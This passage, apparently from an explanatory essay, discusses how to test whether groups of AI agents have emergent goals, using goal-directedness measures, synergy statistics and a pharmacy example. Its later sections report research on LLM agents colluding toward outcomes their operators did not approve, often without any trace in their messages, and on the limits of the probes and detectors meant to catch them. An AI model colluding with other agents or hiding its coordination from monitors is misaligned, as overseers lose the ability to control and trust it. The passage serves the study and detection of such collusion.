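In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country then chooses the level that maximises the sum of their utilities. That sum has exactly the form the simple model assumes, so the small remaining error comes from the neural network. The country's goal here is a compromise between its citizens' goals. No such exact result is known for median voting, which makes the 88.6% more informative.

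A random dictator is a citizen whom the program picks by chance to decide for the whole country. The neural network had data on how every citizen's preferences had changed, but not on whom the program would pick. Its failure therefore shows that the country's choices were hard to predict, but not that they lacked a goal. Once the program has picked a dictator, the country behaves exactly like a single agent, because that citizen makes all its choices.

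The baseline is also easy to beat. A network that learned to forecast pollution directly from citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well. A comparison with such a network would show whether assuming a goal improved the forecasts.

### When a group cannot be an agent

If every outcome is worth the same to a system, whatever it does is a best choice. Anything, including a rock, can therefore be described as an agent that perfectly pursues a constant utility function. No observation can contradict this description because it predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude the rock by defining a non-trivial agent as one whose way of responding changes under at least one change to the other rules in the system. A system whose way of responding changes at random still meets this definition, since random changes are also optimal when every outcome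 is worth the same. A useful claim about a system's goal therefore has to specify how its way of responding will change.

They then prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. The main condition is that every member involved in the group's decision keeps the same decision rule whatever else in the system changes. The other two are that every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the simple model distinguishes all the situations to which the group responds.

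This is because each member responds to a given situation in the same way however the rest of the system is set, so the members together do too. If the simple model keeps every situation distinct, its responses must also stay the same. The group may still react to events, as when fixed rules make it reorder aspirin whenever stocks run low, but it never changes how it reacts.

If a simple model merges situations that the members treat differently, the group's policy can seem to change when it hasn't. Suppose the pharmacy agents follow a fixed rule to buy from Alder when a flood has emptied the shelves and from Birch when a sale has emptied them. If the model records only that the shelves are empty, the group will seem to change its policy in the rainy season, even though its members are still following the same rule.

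This result applies to the large simulated groups in Flint and colleagues' naming game, where each agent's responses came from a fixed table. Those agents would have used the same table if the researchers had changed the points for a match. In a model that distinguishes all their possible memories, the group therefore can't count as a non-trivial agent, however reliably it settles on one word. The proposition doesn't cover groups whose members adapt to such a change, which include most groups of language models that can read about it.

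### How strongly a system pursues a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a given goal than by guessing at random. This suits systems that pursue a goal imperfectly better than a pass-or-fail test does. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best forecast that assumes the mouse seeks cheese imperfectly gives an 80% probability to its going towards the cheese and 20% to its going the other way. The forecast's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does, which is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese, and also for one that always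 runs away from it, because avoiding cheese is just as predictable. It would be 0 for a mouse that can't affect whether it gets the cheese.

To apply the measure to a group, one could treat all its members' actions as a single combined decision. But the score depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same circumstances gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one outcome only through another, it scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate outcome as for goals about the final one, even if the intermediate outcome is only a means. If the pharmacy group can fill its shelves only by choosing a wholesaler, it must score at least as high for goals about wholesalers as for goals about shelves.

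A low score may mean only that the system is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to measure blocks and build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The researchers tested each step separately to estimate how tall a tower the model was capable of building. They then scored its actual tower on a scale from 0, the height expected from random choices, to 1, the height its abilities allowed. If those heights were 14 and 18 centimetres, a 16-centimetre tower would score 0.5. Most models scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements during the full task than when measuring was their only job. Encouraging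 prompts helped only somewhat. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between being unable and being unwilling is still useful.

Arghal and colleagues used a different check on the language model that moved through a grid. They reflected and rotated the grids, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, and found no significant difference in the model's behaviour, so it was responding to the task rather than to a quirk of the layout. But when they left a useless key in a grid with no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The model may just have associated keys with progress, as pharmacy agents might associate Alder with reliability, but an observer could have concluded that it had a separate goal of collecting keys.

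### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect record of what a system does is usually consistent with several goals. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless reasons for this from the serious one. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change its choices in any situation, so there is no real difference to discover. A constant reward also fits any behavior, as with the rock. The serious problem is that two goals may lead to the same actions in the situations observed so far but different actions elsewhere.

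They give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. Watching it for longer in the same maze won't show which. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that several rewards can fit even unlimited data equally well. But an experimenter can learn more by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y has value of its own.

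Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely change an agent's environment needs few experiments to work out its goal. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of outcomes. Each round halves the number of candidates for its favourite, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 outcomes. The experimenter then uses gambles between the best and worst outcomes to measure how much the agent values the rest. The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that its goal stays the same across experiments. A group that writes everything down might not meet the second assumption, because its record of one experiment could influence its goal in the next.

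Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that wants its patients to do well and knows exactly how two treatments have worked. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two beliefs about how blood pressure affects the illness fit all the earlier data but lead to opposite choices of treatment. If a group does something unexpected after an intervention, its beliefs may be the reason, as with the July agents that misunderstood how their scorer worked.

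Goal-directedness is even harder to measure in groups. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each has to reason about the other's reasoning. The calculations soon become unmanageable, and measures that treat everything outside one mouse as passive surroundings no longer work. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal can always be described more finely. For example, "keep Alder" and "keep a supplier that takes back unsold stock" might both fit every order the pharmacy group has placed.

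That conclusion seems too strong for practical purposes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the remaining possibilities often all lead to the same outcome in a given application, so there is no need to choose between them. The owner of the pharmacies needs to distinguish only between goals that call for different remedies.

### A protocol for a group of language models

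The owner could begin by copying the whole pharmacy system, including its shared file, and connecting the copies to simulated wholesalers. Every test would then start from the same point, and no test would affect the next. Because language models' outputs vary from run to run, the owner would repeat each test many times.

Before the tests, the owner writes down the rival explanations and what each predicts. A negative result counts only against the goals on that list. Every row of the table below assumes that Birch has become cheaper and more reliable than Alder and that the agents know this. Unless otherwise noted, the entries show where most orders should go.

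| Further change | The group wants full shelves at a reasonable cost | Invoice checkers query unfamiliar layouts | Agents copy past orders | The group wants to keep its account with Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Birch | Alder | Alder | At least some to Alder |
| Birch copies Alder's invoice layout | Birch | Some move to Birch | Alder | At least some to Alder |
| The file shows past orders from Birch, not Alder | Birch | Alder | Birch | At least some to Alder |
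| Alder will close the account after any month with no orders or more than 100 boxes | Birch | Over 100 boxes from Alder | Over 100 boxes from Alder | Between 1 and 100 boxes from Alder |

The last row is the same kind of test for the group as the slippery ice was for the mouse. Buying a lot from Alder now causes the group to lose the account. A group that has the goal of keeping the account should therefore buy less, while agents that order from Alder out of habit will lose it.

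The owner should also run a copy of the group that is explicitly told to keep the account open. If this copy fails, the test is too hard, and the owner can't infer anything about the group's goals from a failure without the instructions. Everitt and colleagues take the same precaution when they measure abilities separately.

The owner also has to test the group goal against an explanation based on the members. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to obtain one with the approach Flint and colleagues used. Researchers question single agents repeatedly and calculate the group's behaviour from their answers. The owner can do this for all ten roles to forecast each test, then make a second set of forecasts using the model with a single decision-maker, and compare both sets with what happens. To keep the comparison fair, neither model's makers may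 change it after seeing the results.

The owner should next change the group itself, making two kinds of change separately. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) distinguishes interventions that strengthen the agents, such as using a different model, from those that change how the agents observe and report to one another. For the first kind, the owner replaces one agent at a time with a different model, or with a simple program that repeats the agent's old responses and can't adapt. For the second, the owner keeps the same ten agents but changes the order in which they act, or stops them from reading one another's notes. If the attachment to Alder persists when any single agent is replaced but disappears when the agents can't read one another's notes, their interaction sustains it. The attachment could still be a convention, so this result supports a group goal only together with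 the result in the last row of the table.

The case for a group goal would fail if the forecasts based on single agents were as accurate as those based on one decision-maker. It would also fail if the group let the account close but the copy with explicit instructions kept it open. If one agent, tested alone with the same news about Alder, cut its orders to save the account, the goal would be real but would belong to that agent.

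## Measuring coordination and reading agents' messages

An owner who suspects that the pharmacy agents have a goal of their own could experiment on a copy of the system, but experiments take time, and it may not be obvious which ones to run. The system's ordinary records also contain evidence. Statistics can show how much the agents' actions depend on one another, and the agents' messages and written reasoning can show what they were trying to do.

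### Information that only the group carries

Suppose the owner announces a code from 0 to 9 each day, and two agents must each write a digit so that the last digit of their sum matches the code. The first agent picks at random. The second sees that digit and picks the one that makes the sum match. If the code is 7, they might write 9 and 8 one day and 2 and 5 another. An observer who recorded both agents' digits could work out the code every time, but one who recorded only one agent's digits would find no connection with the code, because every digit appears equally often whatever the code is.

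Researchers use the word synergy for information about an outcome that the members carry jointly and that none carries alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish it from redundant and unique information. If both agents simply wrote down the code, the information would be redundant, since either digit would be enough. If the first wrote the code and the second wrote a random digit, the information would be unique to the first. In all these cases the two digits together reveal the code completely, which amounts to log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. In general, if X₁ and X₂ are the agents' actions and Y is the outcome, the information splits up as

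I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergy.

Researchers can calculate from the records how much the agents reveal together and how much each reveals alone. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so they have to define one of the parts themselves. They often set the redundant part equal to the amount the less informative agent reveals alone.

This definition can produce synergy where there is no coordination. Suppose two agents never interact, and each repeats its own last move, high or low, nine times in ten. Each agent's current move gives 0.53 bits of information about the pair's next moves, and both together give 1.06. The definition counts 0.53 bits as redundant, although each agent's move predicts only its own next move, and the remaining 0.53 as synergy. A synergy score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that uncoordinated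 agents would get.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) made such comparisons with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, an agent learns only whether the group's total was too high or too low. It doesn't know the others' guesses or how many other agents there are.

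Agents that all think alike usually fail. If the target is 237, ten guesses of 23 add up to 230 and ten guesses of 24 add up to 240, so the total swings between too low and too high. To succeed, the agents have to make different guesses, such as seven guessing 24 and three guessing 23.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt included advice to guess the middle of the range that was still possible. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a systematic engineer who likes classical music. The third, which I'll call the teamwork prompt, added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

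Riedl used two main tests. The pair test measures how much synergy two agents' current guesses carry about their next guesses. The group test looks at the group's error V, which is its total minus the target, and calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when one adds up what each reveals. Redundancy counts against the group here. If all ten agents always made the same guess, the formula would subtract the same information ten times, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy.

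To separate coordination from coincidence, Riedl recalculated the scores after shuffling the data in two ways. Swapping guesses between agents within a round keeps the group's total the same but destroys any consistent roles. Rearranging short blocks of rounds breaks the link between what the agents did earlier and what they did later. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But rearranging rounds also disrupts each agent's own habits, so Riedl removed steady trends from the guesses. As a further check, Riedl used a baseline group of simple programs that each followed the feedback and ignored the others.

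Chance alone would produce significant synergy in about 5% of groups on the pair test. The test found it in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with the persona prompt and 18% with the teamwork prompt, which instructed agents to think about one another. But the combined guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only with the teamwork prompt. Three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best two among them, which suggests that the agents were mostly aligning with the group's feedback rather than combining in more complicated ways.

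The group test gave weaker evidence. Only about 3.5% of groups passed it, which is no more than chance would produce, although scores across all the groups tended to be above zero with every prompt. The pair test's results also depend on the analysis. Riedl's main analysis sorted guesses into low and high. When guesses were sorted into three categories and steady trends were removed, synergy appeared with the plain and persona prompts but not with the teamwork prompt. When the three-category analysis used the simple programs as the baseline, synergy appeared only with the teamwork prompt. There is reasonable evidence that some of these groups coordinated, but much less evidence about which prompt caused it.

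Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. The last two columns list the prompts for which scores were significantly above zero after correction.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, teamwork | Pair test positive | Group test positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | Persona | Plain |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | Persona | All three |
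| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | Plain, teamwork | Persona, teamwork |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | All three | Persona, teamwork |

Synergy didn't reliably predict success in these results. Groups using the small Llama model showed some synergy but nearly always failed, while Gemini groups did best with the persona prompt, where the pair test detected no synergy. With GPT-4.1, success rates didn't differ significantly between prompts, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups that had both did better, perhaps because agents need to respond to the same feedback and divide the work. All these models are now old, and newer ones might coordinate differently.

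### Why synergy doesn't reveal a goal

Suppose the two agents with the daily code always make the last digit of their sum three too high. Their digits still reveal the code completely, and the synergy is still 3.32 bits, but they get the code wrong every day. The statistic measures how closely their moves fit together, and it would be the same whether they wanted to match the code, wanted to miss it or had no aim. Riedl similarly notes that synergy arises in simple systems such as models of contagion.

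In the guessing game, every prompt told the agents to help the group reach the number, so we know the groups had a shared goal. The synergy was at most evidence of how they pursued it.

A group can also have a goal without showing any synergy. If the pharmacy group sent every order to Alder, Alder's share would never vary, so the agents' actions could carry no information about it. A group that achieved its goal perfectly would score zero for synergy until something disturbed it. Copies that pursued the goal in the same way might also score low, because their information would be redundant.

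Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it shows synergy, but they acknowledge that the result depends on the analyst's choice of parts, outcome, timescale and definition of redundancy. To test for synergy about Alder's share of orders, the owner would already have to suspect that Alder mattered. The pair test avoids this by predicting the agents' own next moves, but a positive result would give no information about Alder. The full calculation also becomes impractical with six or more agents. Researchers usually examine pairs or triplets instead, so they can miss a pattern that appears only across all ten agents.

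### What agents write down

Messages can give direct evidence of what agents want. They may contain a stated aim, a request to take on part of a plan, or an objection from an agent that wants something else. The sequence of messages can also be evidence of where an agent got a goal. If an ordering agent first mentions protecting the account with Alder just after a colleague has urged it to, the goal may have passed from the colleague to the ordering agent. Investigators could follow assignments from agent to agent in this way on the message board of July 2026.

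But a goal that no member holds may never appear in a message. If orders kept returning to Alder only because it was the one wholesaler that passed several agents' separate checks, each agent would honestly explain why it had rejected some other wholesaler, and none would mention a preference for Alder.

Readers can also see a purpose that isn't there, as they might have with the talk of cooperation among Lee's sellers. An agent's explanation is evidence of its aim only if the aim also helps predict the agent's behaviour.

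Research on collusion suggests how much agents' messages leave out. Collusion here means some agents working together towards an outcome their operator hasn't approved. It should be easier to detect than an emergent goal, because the colluding members hold the goal themselves. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of these discussions, some members had secret instructions to push for the option the evidence didn't support.

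In 57% of those attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a detector that was given the side each agent had publicly taken in every round. With false alarms limited to 1% of the other discussions, it caught 5% of the attempts. However, most of the attempts without public argument failed, and only 19% of the successful attempts were of this kind. Public messages therefore gave more warning of successful collusion than of collusion in general.

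Agents may write even less about collusion when nobody told them to collude. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, studied pairs of agents that accepted each other's work without being able to check it properly, as in Cahyono's experiment. The agents' justifications and reflections described the coordination in only 2 of 229 cases. Rose and colleagues don't know whether the agents in the other cases colluded deliberately or just judged badly. Mohsin and Rahman, however, found agents colluding openly in their messages when they examined other researchers' records of the same kind of task. How much agents' messages reveal about collusion therefore seems to vary even between similar tasks.

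### Comparing what happens inside the agents

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise patterns in them. Rose and colleagues trained probes on agents that had instructions to collude, then combined the results for each group. A detector's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen case of collusion above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their detectors scored 1.00 on committee discussions like those in the training data. On tasks with a different structure, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a 1% false alarm rate. On the pairs that colluded without instructions, three of the five methods did no better than chance and the best scored 0.73.

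Mohsin and Rahman found that such probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. They added agents that received the same secret instruction but refused to follow it, and the published kind of probe couldn't distinguish these refusers from the colluders. Their own best probe separated the two groups with a score of 1.00, but the score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. They also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that had coordinated honestly.

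The probes can detect more than an instruction, though. When Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to collude, without mentioning that aim in any prompt, their two probes still scored 0.93 or higher. But with thresholds set on the earlier data, one probe raised false alarms in at least a fifth of honest discussions, and the other missed 86% of the collusion. Activations may reveal a goal that a member was never told to hold, but these probes aren't yet reliable alarms.

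Probes also need examples of collusion to learn from. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, avoid this need by comparing agents that run on the same model. They translate each agent's activations into a weighted list of words the model is inclined to use, then look for words that two agents share more with each other than with the rest of the group. If "conceal" has a weight of 0.1 for two of four agents and zero for the others, it adds 0.1 to that pair's score. If it has a weight of 0.1 for all four, it adds nothing, because the method subtracts what the pair shares with the others.

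The method scored 0.92 when the honest agents all had the same role, but only 0.52 when they had different roles and the researchers observed each agent just once. Agents with similar jobs think about similar things, so the method might mistake the two invoice checkers in the pharmacy group for conspirators. It also cancels out whatever the whole group has in common, so it would miss a goal that all ten agents shared.

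Activations have much the same limitation as messages for detecting emergent goals, because most of these methods look for signs of an aim inside individual members. One of Rose and colleagues' methods, the one that scored 0.73 on collusion without instructions, does examine all the members' activations together. In principle, a classifier like this could learn a pattern that exists only across the group. Researchers would need to train it on examples of groups known to have emergent goals, and nobody has a collection of those.

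| Method | Data needed | What a positive result shows | Typical false positives | Typical false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy statistics | Many rounds of every agent's actions, with some variation in the outcome | The agents' actions jointly carry information about the outcome | Individual habits, common trends and short records | Outcomes that never vary, heavy redundancy and patterns among more agents than the test covers |
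| Reading messages and reasoning | Complete logs, including private messages | At least one member has stated an aim or passed it on | Talk that doesn't guide behaviour, and purposes supplied by the reader | Aims that members don't write down, and goals that no member holds |
| Probes trained on collusion | Access to activations and labelled examples | A member's activations resemble those of known colluders | Agents that refused an instruction to collude, and honest coordination | Collusion unlike the training examples, and goals that no member holds |
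| Comparing activations between members | Activations of agents that run on the same model | Two members share concepts that the others lack | Members with similar roles | Goals that the whole group shares, and goals that no member holds |

The owner of the pharmacies could start with the messages, which are the easiest to check. If they contain a plan to keep Alder, at least one agent holds the goal, and the owner can ask where that agent got it. If they don't, statistics could still show that invoice queries and past orders jointly predict the next order much better than either does alone. That wouldn't show that the group has that goal, but it would give the owner a reason to begin the experiments by separating the invoice checkers from the ordering agents.
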